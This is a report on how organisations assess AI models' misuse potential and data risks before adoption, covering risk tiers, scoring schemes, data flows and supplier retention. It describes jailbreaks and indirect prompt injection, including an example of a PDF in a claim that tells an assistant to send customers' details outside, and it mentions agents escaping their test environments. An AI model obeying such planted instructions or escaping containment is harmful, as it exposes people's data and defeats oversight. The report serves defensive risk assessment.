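# How organisations assess an AI model's misuse potential and data risks before adopting it

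## What does an organisation assess before it adopts an AI model?

Most organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI), such as hospitals, banks and government departments, take a model that another company trained and use it with their own records, staff and customers. A model here is a large neural network trained on text, images and other data to produce answers, documents or computer code on request. Before adopting one, a careful organisation checks who might misuse it, how much harm they could do and what data the model would have access to. Governments, banks, standards bodies and researchers have written procedures for this check, which differ in what they measure and how they reach a rating.

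An AI model's developer trains it and decides whether to release it. The supplier provides the model, or a product that contains it, and may be the developer or a company that builds on the developer's work. The adopter uses a model it did not build. For example, if an insurer buys claims-handling software from a small firm, and the software sends each claim to a model from a large AI laboratory, the laboratory is the developer, the small firm is the supplier and the insurer is the adopter.

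The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats buying an AI model and putting it into service as separate jobs in its *Appendix A*, a list of the roles people play around an AI system. People with financial, legal or policy authority handle procurement. The deployment team pilots the system, checks that it works with older software and makes sure it complies with regulations. NIST also warns in the appendix that technology from outside may be opaque, and that the company behind it may tolerate risks that the buyer would not.

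### Two meanings of "before deployment"

Developers use "before deployment" to mean before release, while the model is still inside the company, but for an adopter it means before use, when the model may already have been public for a year. From here on, this report mainly covers the adopter's check.

A model that passes the developer's check can still fail the adopter's. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) points out that developers often do not know how others will use their systems. Adopters may not realise that their own use carries different risks from those the developer considered. The two may also measure risk differently, and the developer may not disclose its method.

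A developer's assessment starts from the model, the trained network itself, while an adopter has to assess a whole system, which includes the model and its instructions, data connections, tools, filters and users. The same model poses little danger when it checks spelling in a press office, but considerably more when it serves as an assistant that can open patients' files and send email.

In *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025) at IBM argued that a model's use should determine which risks matter, and they proposed a procedure for identifying those risks. An occasional false summary matters little to someone reading film reviews, but it is serious for someone relying on a summary of a legal contract. They therefore examine the use, its context, the training data, the model and the prompt (the text that goes into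 the model) separately. This could save work, because an adopter that has already identified a model's own risks can reuse those findings in a second project and assess only the new use and its context. They published an initial design with an illustrative example, which shows how such a procedure could work but not how well it would work for organisations.

### Four ways to adopt a model

An organisation can access a model in four ways. Its staff can use a public app, such as ChatGPT, in a browser. Its programmers can connect their own software to a model through an API (application programming interface), which sends each request to the provider's computers and returns the answer. It can buy a product that includes a model, such as a helpdesk program that drafts replies. Or it can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can copy, run and alter, and host it on its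 own machines.

The routes differ in what the adopter can see and control. For example, the adopter may control the system prompt, a set of standing instructions in ordinary language that the builder of an application places before whatever the user types.

| Route | What the adopter can see | What the adopter can control |
|---|---|---|
| Public app | Its staff's questions and the answers, if they work through company accounts | Who may use the app, what they may enter, and the settings the account offers |
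| API | Every request and answer that passes through its own software | The system prompt, data connections, tools, users and any extra filters |
| Supplier's product | The product's behaviour and whatever the supplier documents, which may not include the model's name | Settings, user permissions and which records the product may read |
| Self-hosted open weights | All traffic and the model's parameters, though usually not its training data | Nearly everything, including changes to the model itself |

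A provider that hosts a model can filter requests, watch for abuse, close accounts and fix a weakness for all its customers at once, but the adopter has to send its data to the provider's machines. Self-hosting keeps the data in-house but makes the adopter responsible for all of those protections. It also gives the adopter's technical staff what NIST (2025), in a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, calls "model control". Anyone who can change a model's parameters can retrain it until it stops refusing harmful requests. Some providers offer a weaker form of this power through their APIs by letting customers train a hosted model further on their own examples.

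Whichever of these routes an adopter takes, it knows less about the model than it would like. Piorkowski and colleagues observed that buyers often receive no details of how a developer built a model or tested it for risk. These buyers have to rely on the provider's documentation and public test scores. Developers rarely disclose their training data, so adopters can look for problems in it only by questioning the model many times and studying the answers. An adopter that buys a supplier's product may get even the documentation only through that supplier.

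### Who might misuse it

Misuse is the deliberate use of a model to cause harm. It doesn't include cases where a model gives bad medical advice by mistake or pursues aims of its own. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports on a meeting of more than 400 people from government, industry and universities. NIST's announcement of the report lists misuse, malfunction and unintended actions as distinct sources of harm.

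Misuse can come from an organisation's own staff, its customers, or outsiders who never log in. For example, an insurer might adopt an assistant that reads incoming email, opens claim files and drafts replies. A claims handler could ask it for an ex-partner's medical history. If the insurer also puts a chatbot on its website, a customer could use it to make a fraudulent claim more convincing. An outsider could hide instructions for the assistant in an email to the insurer.

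The insurer's defences against the stranger differ greatly from its defences against the other two. NIST separates attacks by a system's main user from attacks by a third party who plants something in the material the system reads. In the second kind, the user is often the victim. An outsider may therefore be able to attack a tool that only employees can open, if the tool reads mail from outside.

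NIST also has its own category for misuse, "misuse enablement", which is narrower than the meaning used here. It covers people who deliberately get around a system's technical restrictions. The prying claims handler doesn't do this, because the assistant has permission to open the file, even though the handler should not be asking for it. An organisation that worked only from a catalogue of attacks would overlook this case, even though it takes no technical skill.

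### Data, safeguards and the risk that remains

Data sensitivity is how much harm would result if someone disclosed the data, altered it or made it unavailable. The insurer's claim files, which contain diagnoses and bank details, are far more sensitive than its published price list. Data sensitivity also affects misuse potential, because a misuser can try to extract any records that the adopter connects to the model.

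A safeguard is a measure that makes misuse harder, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, limiting access or monitoring use. If the insurer lets its assistant open only the file for the current claim, the prying employee learns much less. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's public database, *AI Risk Mitigations*, lists 2,206 proposed measures from 47 documents. Its compilers caution that it cannot show which measures organisations use or how well they work.

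Two kinds of attack on safeguards come up often. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. For example, a customer might word a request for a forged repair invoice so that the insurer's chatbot complies. Agent hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection, means hiding instructions in emails, documents or web pages so that a model working on them acts for the attacker. An agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps with the help of tools. A PDF in a claim could contain a line telling the assistant to send other customers' details to an outside address. The attack is possible because, as NIST explains, a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads through the same channel.

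In 2025, NIST advised designing systems on the assumption that the model can and will produce malicious output if malicious people gain access to it. This is useful to an adopter, which can seldom repair the model but can usually decide what the model may access. NIST (2026) released a draft successor to the taxonomy on 9 November, which focuses on agents and is open for public comment until 18 December.

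Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards. Even if the insurer restricts file access and filters outgoing mail, an employee can photograph a screen. NIST treats risk as a combination of an event's probability and the severity of its consequences. It defines "risk tolerance" as an organisation's readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its aims. Because tolerance varies, two organisations can agree on every finding about a model, yet one may adopt it while the other rejects it.

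### Where the vocabulary comes from

Much of this shared language of risk goes back to NIST's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework*, published in January 2023 after 18 months of work with more than 240 organisations. It applies to any sector. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) groups the work into four functions: govern (settle policies and responsibilities), map (establish the context and what could go wrong), measure (analyse and test) and manage (set priorities and act). The framework does not specify how much risk an organisation should accept. NIST added a companion document on generative AI in July 2024 and, in April 2026, a concept note for a version aimed at critical infrastructure. Version 1.0 remains current in early December 2026, though NIST states on the framework's main web page that a revision is under way. Some of the changes are political. In its AI Action Plan of July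 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

Newer US documents may also confuse an adopter because an executive order of 29 September 2026 directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". Elsewhere, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Dickey explained in *AI by any other name?* that the order uses the existing legal definition of AI, so for now the new term covers the same systems and nobody has to rewrite old contracts or regulations. Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still write "AI". NIST's page is now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), but the framework on it keeps its old name.

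### The usual order of an assessment

Organisations differ in the details, but an assessment tends to run as follows.

1. The adopter describes the use: what the system will do, who will use it, what it can read and what actions it can take.
2. A few quick questions place the use in a risk tier, a level such as low, moderate or high that determines how much scrutiny it receives.
3. Staff review the data, listing the records the model will see, how sensitive they are and where copies will go.
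4. They write misuse scenarios, each of which names a person, the access that person has and the harm that could follow.
5. The adopter, or a firm it hires, tries out those scenarios on the system before real users and real data are at stake.
6. The adopter collects evidence from the supplier on matters it cannot test for itself, such as how long the supplier keeps its data.
7. Someone with the authority to do so weighs the residual risk against the benefit, and approves the use, attaches conditions or refuses it.
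8. The adopter reassesses the system after a set period, or sooner if something important changes.

The early steps take few resources, and the organisation uses their results to decide how much to put into the later ones. A press office that wants a spelling aid may be finished after the third step, while the insurer's assistant, which can read medical records and send email, needs all eight. An organisation may also have to return to an earlier step. If a test shows that a hostile email can steer the assistant, the insurer may remove its ability to send messages and start again from a new description.

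Some of these steps have become more pressing since agents running on OpenAI and Anthropic models escaped from their test environments in separate incidents. In September 2026, Lauren Kornutick of the research firm Gartner advised adopters in TechTarget's *The AI safety crunch and how enterprises should deal with it* (2026) to build safety into their risk tiers, and to require an independent assessment when they buy from third parties, without waiting for a law that obliges them to. NIST says deployment should stop where severe harm is imminent or already happening, or where a catastrophe is possible, until the organisation can manage the risk.

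The last step matters, even though adopters may be tempted to skip it once the system is running and people depend on it. A test captures a model's weaknesses only at one moment, as NIST notes, and the result can go out of date when someone invents a new attack or the developer improves the model's abilities. A provider can also replace the model behind an API or a product without any change to the adopter's own software.

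## How closely should a proposed use be examined?

Few organisations have the staff to test every proposed use of AI thoroughly, so most frameworks first sort uses into risk tiers. Mistakes at this step are hard to correct later. An organisation that puts a dangerous use in its lowest tier skips the tests that would have revealed the danger. If nearly every use is in the highest tier, reviewers cannot tell which to examine first.

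### A banking workbook with five scores

FS-ISAC is the financial sector's organisation for sharing information about security threats. Its *Generative AI Vendor Risk Assessment Guide* (2024) explains how to use an Excel workbook for firms that are considering a generative AI product. Staff from Goldman Sachs, Wells Fargo, Mastercard and other companies contributed to the guide. The February 2024 edition still appears to be current. A separate FS-ISAC paper, *More Opportunity, Less Risk* (2025), covers protecting data.

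A risk manager at the firm scores each of five domains 1, 2 or 3: the use case, business integration, the use of confidential data, business resiliency (whether the firm could keep operating if the product failed) and the potential for exposure, for example to regulators. The highest score sets the level of due diligence, meaning how many questions the firm asks the supplier.

| Level | Typical use | Questions the level adds |
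|---|---|---|
| 1 | Research, development or education | Privacy notices, the underlying model, information security, API connections, the supplier's own suppliers |
| 2 | Output feeds business processes, or prompts contain confidential company data | Legal compliance, handling of software weaknesses, model validation, the supplier's moderation |
| 3 | Content for customers, or a part in critical business processes | Data retention, change management, audits, security settings, logs, prevention of data leaks |

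The questions fall into seven categories: general information about the product; what the supplier does with the firm's data and when it deletes them; how the supplier trains, checks and updates the model; security; the product's connections to the firm's own technology; compliance with laws and regulations; and "Nth party" risk, which comes from the supplier's suppliers and their suppliers in turn. A second, optional questionnaire goes to the firm's own staff. A manager who sends it out first will know more about the intended use when choosing the five scores.

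By default, the guide adds questions about data retention only at level 3, but a firm at level 2 may put confidential data into its prompts. Firms can move any question to a different level, and those that handle confidential data have good reason to move the retention questions down.

The workbook gathers the scores and answers into a final report but does not turn them into a risk rating. FS-ISAC leaves that to each firm because firms differ in size, complexity and tolerance for risk, though it says a future version may try to quantify risks. A level 3 product therefore calls for many questions, but the answers may be reassuring.

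Some methods do not use scores. *A heuristic approach to identifying GenAI risks*, from FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, has eight steps. The assessor defines the use, identifies the data, examines the model, considers the effect of its output, checks the relevant regulations, looks at security, lists controls and records a decision. The assessor ends up with specific statements, such as "the model will receive customers' addresses", and matches each one to a control. A reviewer learns more from these statements than from a number, but an organisation would struggle to use them to rank 200 proposals.

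### What different ways of combining scores conceal

In the guide's example, business resiliency scores 3, so the firm must give the product a level 3 review. If the other four domains score 1, the average is 1.4, and an organisation that rounded averages to the nearest whole number would place the product at level 1.

| Five domain scores | Highest score | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 3, 1 | 3 | 1.4 |
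| 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

An average hides a single severe problem among several minor ones. The first and second rows have the same average, although a product whose failure could halt a bank is very different from one with two moderate concerns. Adding harmless domains also lowers the average without making the product safer. With five more domains that each score 1, the first row's average falls to 1.2.

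Under the highest-level rule, the overall tier equals the highest rating on any single factor. This avoids both problems but treats the first and third rows alike. It also puts more uses in the top tier as a framework adds factors. If each factor independently has a 10% chance of scoring 3, about 41% of uses would reach the top tier with five factors, and about 72% with twelve. Because one score can decide the outcome, a manager who wants a quick approval may only need to argue a single 3 down to a 2.

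A points system can give more weight to the questions that matter most, and it reflects how moderate concerns add up. But strength in one area can offset weakness in another, and someone has to choose the weights and the cut-offs between tiers.

### Canada's points system

Canada's federal government has used an approach of this kind for years. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers any system that makes or supports an administrative decision about a client (Government of Canada, 2025). It would therefore apply to software that recommends whether to grant a benefit, but not to a press office's spelling aid. Departments must complete an online questionnaire when design begins and again before the system goes live, and must publish the final result.

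The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* contains 65 questions about risk, grouped into six areas, and 41 about measures to reduce that risk.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

Many questions are yes-or-no, and others have a scale of answers. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) shows, for example, that departments rate a decision's effects as reversible, likely reversible, difficult to reverse or irreversible. They also select the highest security classification of the system's input data.

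The department's points, as a percentage of 169, determine the impact level. Level I (little to no impact) runs up to 25%, Level II (moderate) from 26% to 50%, Level III (high) from 51% to 75% and Level IV (very high) from 76%. Higher levels bring stricter requirements for outside review and human involvement. The mitigation questions are worth up to 77 points. A department that earns at least 80% of them may deduct 15% from its risk score, with no deduction below that threshold.

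For example, suppose a department plans a system that recommends decisions on disability benefits, and its risk answers add up to 90 points.

1. The raw score is 90 out of 169, or 53%, which is Level III.
2. With 61 mitigation points, the department has 79% of the 77 available. It gets no deduction and stays at Level III.
3. With 62 points it has 81%, and the risk score falls by 15%, from 90 to 76.5.
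4. The new score is 76.5 out of 169, or 45%, which is Level II.

The first 61 mitigation points therefore have no effect on the project's level, and the next one moves it down a level. But a project with a raw score of 90% or more stays at Level IV however good its safeguards are.

The totals can also hide a severe problem. A project with the worst possible answer to every question about impact, and no points elsewhere, would score 52 out of 169, or 31%, which is Level II, "moderate impact". Real projects would score points in other areas too, but the highest-level rule would put even this project at the top level.

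The instructions on missing information are a more practical weakness. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments that don't know the answer to a question to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, where a lower score means less credit, but on risk questions it can put a department that knows little about a purchased system in a lower tier than one that has investigated it. Anyone may reuse the questionnaire, but adopters outside Canada would do better to score unknown risks as high until they know the answer.

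### Tiers set by policy and law

Governments can also set tiers by naming the uses that need more care, so that less depends on how individual staff score each use. Memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Executive Office of the President, 2025), has US federal agencies separate "high-impact" uses from all others. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on critical infrastructure, on strategic assets such as classified information, or on people's rights, health, safety or access to things like credit and jobs.

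The memo presumes that 15 kinds of use, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects and hiring federal employees, are high-impact when they meet the "principal basis" test. An official who thinks a listed use falls outside the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary.

Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for high-impact uses. They must test the system before deployment, complete an impact assessment, monitor the system, train its operators, provide human oversight, offer people a way to appeal and, where appropriate, take feedback from users and the public. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the impact assessment. An agency that cannot inspect a supplier's model may rely on queries alone to test it. The chief AI officer can waive individual practices, and small,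 temporary pilots are exempt if that officer certifies them.

Whether a use counts as high-impact depends largely on the phrase "principal basis". FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, advised agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact. OPM reasoned that when an official independently reviews the supporting data and logic before adopting the AI's work, that review provides the justification for the decision. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, replied that a tool that summarises and recommends candidates can strongly affect who gets a job without being subject to the minimum practices.

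M-25-21 allows an agency to classify a use as high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, and OPM accepts that oversight alone does not exempt a use. The disagreement is about how officials will behave. An official who reads only the AI's summaries of 300 applications is not reviewing the data independently. But the agency chooses the tier before the system is in use, when it can only assume that its officials will be diligent.

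The European Union's AI Act also assigns tiers by use. Its "high-risk" category includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as the National Law Review lists them, along with AI built into products already covered by safety legislation, such as medical devices. The Act puts most of the duties for these systems on the companies that provide them, but also sets requirements for "deployers", its word for organisations that use a system.

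Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024) sets out the main obligations. A deployer must follow the instructions for use, give competent people responsibility for oversight, look after data quality and monitor the system. If a risk appears, it must inform those concerned and suspend use. It must also keep logs for at least six months, and public bodies must assess the effects on fundamental rights, as INNOQ's *Article 26* notes. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace, and public authorities to register their use.

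None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days beforehand. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*) and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 26*). The European Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still in draft in July 2026, according to Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus*. A company that signs a three-year contract for recruitment software today will still be using it when the duties begin, so it makes sense to settle the tier and the supplier's help with logs and instructions before signing.

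### Autonomy and tool access

None of these schemes deals mainly with agents. The danger an agent poses depends heavily on what it can do without approval, such as sending messages, changing records or spending money. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, July 2026) scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions.

Three of the dimensions concern data: its sensitivity, the harm that could come from accumulating it, and the ways it could leave the system. Most of the others concern the agent's powers. An agent scores 1 for action authority if it can only read or advise, 2 if it can create or change content, and 3 if it can carry out full transactions. Scores for system reach run from access to a single internal system up to access to outside systems. Other dimensions cover how long the agent retains information, whether people can undo its actions, how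 many people a failure could affect, and whether it controls other agents.

The assessor also places the agent on a five-level scale of autonomy. At the first level the user directs every action, at the third the agent leads and consults the user, and at the fifth the user can only watch. These details distinguish systems that look the same on a supplier's price list, such as an email assistant that drafts replies for approval and one that sends them itself.

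ARC puts an agent in the high tier if it scores 3 on any dimension or has the fifth level of autonomy. An agent is medium if its highest score is 2 or its average is at least 1.5, and low if every score is 1. Under these rules the average never changes the tier, although Liu and colleagues say it helps to separate medium from low. An agent whose scores are all 1 has an average of 1, and any agent with a 2 or a 3 is already medium or high. Apart from the autonomy criterion, ARC therefore applies the highest-level rule.

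In the paper's illustrative profiles of seven types of agent, four fall in the high tier, three in the medium and none in the low. Even a tool that suggests code as a programmer types is medium, because it keeps some memory during a session and may see confidential code. The rule is designed to catch cases such as a decision support system that handles regulated data, which averages only 1.42 but reaches the high tier on data sensitivity alone.

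The profile for agents that handle purchases and payments shows how much a rating can depend on the scorer. The agents receive a 1 for action authority, the score for systems that can only read or advise, although the paper describes them as executing financial transactions. A score of 3, which the rubric assigns to full transaction authority, would move them from medium to high. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that users may interpret the dimensions differently. A later section covers how often assessors disagree in practice.

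They also answer the objection that their rule is too strict and could discourage useful products. They reply that no number of low-risk properties should offset one high-risk property, and that an early warning gives developers time to build protections. This argument is a good reason to examine a system closely. But a system with one problem may need only one remedy, so the argument is a weaker reason to apply the full set of top-tier controls, which can include third-party validation and board approval.

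ARC is meant for agents that an organisation creates itself, and leaves procurement risks to future versions. It suits an insurer that builds an assistant on a model accessed through an API. An insurer that buys a finished product may not know what the agent keeps in memory or which outside services it contacts, and would have to ask the supplier before filling in the scores.

### Whether deliberate misuse affects the tier

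In most of these schemes, the possibility that someone will abuse the system on purpose has little or no direct effect on the tier.

| Scheme | Where misuse comes in | Direct effect on the tier |
|---|---|---|
| FS-ISAC guide | None of the five domains is specifically about it | None, unless the assessor considers it under another domain |
| FINOS heuristic | The security step, which covers attacks and undetected misuse | There is no tier, but the findings shape the controls |
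| Canada's assessment | A yes-or-no question about exploitation by malicious actors | Small, since the whole project area carries 13% of the risk points |
| M-25-21 | A list of things that can create or worsen risk | None, because the definition depends on the decision the AI supports |
| EU AI Act | Not part of the list of high-risk uses | None |
| TrustX ARC | A checklist for coding assistants that includes prompt injection | None, though it affects which controls the method recommends |

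M-25-21 recognises that AI can make intentional harm easier and that attackers can manipulate it, but these points appear in its general discussion of risk. Its definition of risks from the use of AI excludes the security and confidentiality of the data that goes into a model. An agency's assistant could therefore read thousands of personal files, make no decisions and fall below the high-impact threshold, even though a hostile email might get it to disclose those files. Other federal security and privacy rules would still apply to it.

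In banking, the gap may come partly from a division of labour. FS-ISAC's *Financial Services and AI* (2024) describes six papers for different departments. The ones on attacks and threats are mainly for cybersecurity and fraud teams, while the supplier workbook is for procurement, technology and privacy staff. The people who set the level of scrutiny may not know how criminals would use the product.

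Many systems that are open to misuse reach a high tier anyway because they handle sensitive data or deal with the public. The insurer's claims assistant would score 3 for data sensitivity under ARC even if nobody had considered the prying employee. A system open to misuse is most likely to be scored too low when its data is harmless and the danger lies in the model's abilities. Suppose a laboratory sets up a model to answer questions about published chemistry papers. The model has no memory, takes no actions and sees only public data, so an assessor who pictures ordinary use could score every dimension at 1, even though a member of staff who wanted help making a poison would have the same access as everyone else.

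An adopter can address this without a new framework by scoring each factor twice, once for the intended use and once for the worst plausible misuse, and keeping the higher score. In the chemistry example, the number of people who could be harmed would rise from one user to many, and the system would move to the high tier.

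## How sensitive is the data the model will handle?

An organisation needs to find out what data a system handles and where that data goes before it can judge how much harm a leak, an alteration or a loss would cause. The text that staff type in is easy to identify, but the system may also read databases, write logs and leave copies on several companies' computers.

### The path of data through a system

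Suppose a handler at the insurer asks the claims assistant to summarise a claim and attaches a doctor's letter. The assistant's software adds its standing instructions, fetches the customer's policy and earlier claims from a database, and sends everything to the model in one request. The model may then use a tool, for example to check a bank account number. The summary goes into the claim file, and the software logs the whole exchange. A year later, the insurer might use those logs to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the insurer's own examples.

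| Data | Who can see it | How long copies last | Could it train a later model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The user, the adopter's administrators and the model's host | From no storage at all to a month or more at the host | Depends on the host's terms and the account's settings |
| Attached files | The same people, plus any service that stores or converts the files | Often until someone deletes the file or the conversation | Usually under the same terms as prompts |
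| Retrieved records | The model's host, and anyone who can get the assistant to repeat them | The original stays in the database, while the copy follows the host's rules for prompts | Usually under the same terms as prompts |
| Data sent to tools | The operator of each tool, which may be another company | Each operator has its own rules | Each operator has its own terms |
| Outputs | The model's host and everyone who opens the resulting document | As long as the adopter keeps the document, plus any copy at the host | Depends on the host's terms, and the adopter may reuse them too |
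| Logs | The adopter's administrators and security staff, and sometimes the host's reviewers | The adopter and the host each set a period | Yes, if someone later selects them for training |
| Fine-tuning data | The people who prepare it, the company that runs the training and possibly the model's users | At least as long as anyone keeps the tuned model | Yes, that is its purpose |

Retrieved records need particular care because the assistant may have wider access than the person using it. If the assistant's account can open every claim, a handler who is allowed to see only motor claims could use it to get details of a health claim. FS-ISAC recommends both coarse-grained controls, which check whether the user may use a collection of records at all, and fine-grained controls, which check each item in the answer and remove or disguise any the user isn't allowed to see. Fine-grained controls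 are more complex, and firms usually have to build them themselves.

A model can reveal sensitive information by combining items that reveal little separately. An employee's absence dates, a clinic's address and a taxi receipt might together reveal a medical condition. FS-ISAC advises firms to look for such "toxic" combinations before connecting a model to their data. It also warns them not to assume that a dataset approved for one use is approved for others.

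### Coding tools that uploaded whole codebases

Data may travel further than a supplier describes. In July 2026, the pseudonymous researcher cereblab recorded the network traffic of xAI's coding assistant, Grok Build, using their own computer and fake passwords (cereblab, 2026, *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI*).

Any online coding assistant has to send some code to its provider, but Grok Build also uploaded the whole repository, meaning all the project's files and their change history. In one test, cereblab told the tool to reply "OK" and not to open any files. The upload still contained a file with a unique marker that cereblab had planted. A test on a second, unrelated project gave the same result.

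cereblab also ran the tool on a 12-gigabyte folder of random files. It had uploaded about 5.1 gigabytes when cereblab stopped recording, while the requests to the model itself came to only 192 kilobytes. The upload was therefore about 27,800 times larger than what the model received.

The uploads continued after cereblab turned off the "Improve the model" setting. That setting concerns training, but an adopter could easily mistake it for a control over what data leaves its computers. cereblab did not show that xAI had trained a model on the code, and did not test every type of account.

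The company soon stopped the uploads. *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company said it kept no code from customers with zero-data-retention agreements, and that Musk promised to delete everything users had uploaded. Axios noted that nobody outside the company knew how many users were affected, how long the company had stored the data, whether anyone had looked at it or how a customer could confirm its deletion. Developers with passwords or access keys in their code might have to replace them, because deleting the data cannot undo an earlier exposure.

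Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, recounts one user's report that xAI's Grok Build tool had uploaded an entire home directory, including a password manager's database. xAI then published the tool's source code, so outsiders can inspect the program that runs on the user's computer, but not what happens to data on the company's servers.

A similar report followed in September about ZCode, a coding tool from the Chinese company Z.ai. In *Inside ZCode*, the developer ferstar (2026) took the software apart and found that it uploaded the user's entire workspace and its change history. ZCode encrypted the upload, but only Z.ai's server held the decryption keys, so the encryption did not protect the code from Z.ai. The company disabled some of the tool's features after the reports, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *Z.ai Disables ZCode Features Over Privacy Concerns*.

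These two products can't show how common the practice is, but they suggest that an adopter should rate a coding tool by everything in the folders it can read, not just the files that programmers discuss with it. An adopter can also repeat cereblab's basic test by planting fake secrets in a dummy project and recording what leaves the computer. It would have to repeat the test from time to time, because Grok Build's uploads stopped without users installing an update, and a supplier could start uploads in the same way.

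### How long a supplier keeps the data

Many businesses with sensitive data ask for zero data retention, which means the provider deletes prompts and answers once it has processed them. In June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, stopped offering this for its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models and began keeping all prompts and answers for 30 days. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, this overrode earlier zero-retention agreements, though Anthropic would not train on the data and would log any staff access.

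Anthropic made the change to detect misuse. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that sophisticated attackers can spread their work over many sessions and accounts, so a filter that examines each request and then discards it would miss the pattern. But the data a provider stores to catch misuse also gives an intruder, or a dishonest employee of the provider, more to find. An adopter that rates misuse and data sensitivity separately may not notice that a safeguard against misuse increases the risk to its data.

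Many customers objected, especially in regulated industries. Anthropic responded with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets a customer store the monitored data in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems still look for misuse, but they send warnings to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee needs to read the data. OpenAI announced a system in August that also aims to monitor safety without keeping customers' prompts (Willing, 2026, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*).

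Anthropic's *Covered Models*, updated for the company's November 2026 releases, still requires at least 30 days' data retention by default for six models, including Fable 5.2. Anthropic may keep data for longer if it is investigating a safety problem or the law requires it. Eligible customers can temporarily have zero retention for some of these models in their own internal applications while the new system is phased in. For other Claude models, customers keep their existing terms. Two teams in one company could therefore face different retention rules if they use different Claude models.

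Any data a supplier stores may also pass to another company. Character.AI, a service whose users chat with artificial characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 (see its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). State attorneys general say its data covers more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors (Dupré, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, 2026). Many users had told the characters about intimate matters.

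The attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for the handling of Character.ai's user data, but the draft sale contract omitted all nine (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). Later in November, a newly formed company, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, signed an agreement to buy the service. The deal depended on a court order to move the chats without asking users for further consent (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*).

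The same company won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million. Character.AI said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that this was "not a sale of user data to a data buyer", since the new owner will continue to run the service. The new owner will receive users' accounts and chat histories so they can keep using them, but it will not receive the accounts or data of under-18s. The court still has to approve the sale at a hearing planned for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete it around the end of the month.

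Character.AI was a consumer service, and business customers can negotiate stronger terms, as a later section explains. But its users may end up with a different company from the one they chose. An adopter that lists who can see its data should include a future owner of the supplier, particularly if the supplier is a young company that keeps chats indefinitely instead of deleting them before a buyer could acquire them.

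### FIPS 199 and the three kinds of harm

Once an adopter knows what data a system handles and where that data goes, it can rate the harm that could follow. Many US public bodies use FIPS 199, a federal standard that NIST published in 2004, which covers three kinds of loss. Confidentiality is lost when someone sees information they should not, integrity is lost when someone improperly changes or destroys it, and availability is lost when people cannot get to it when they need it.

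The assessor rates each loss separately as low if its adverse effect would be limited, moderate if serious, and high if severe or catastrophic. For example, the insurer might rate two kinds of information as follows.

| Information | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published price list | Low | Moderate | Low |
| Claim files | High | High | Moderate |
| System that uses both | High | High | Moderate |

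The price list is public, so nobody can leak it, but a chatbot that quotes altered prices could cost the insurer money. An organisation that asked only whether its data was secret would miss this risk. For a system that uses several kinds of information, the assessor takes the highest rating in each column. The overall rating is the highest of these three ratings, so the system in the example is rated high.

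FIPS 199 rates how severe the harm would be, not how likely it is. The claim files get the same rating whether the insurer keeps them on a locked computer or pastes them into a public app. The rating is a stable starting point because a new safeguard doesn't change what the data could reveal. But an adopter can't use the rating alone to choose between two systems that handle the same data.

### California's form

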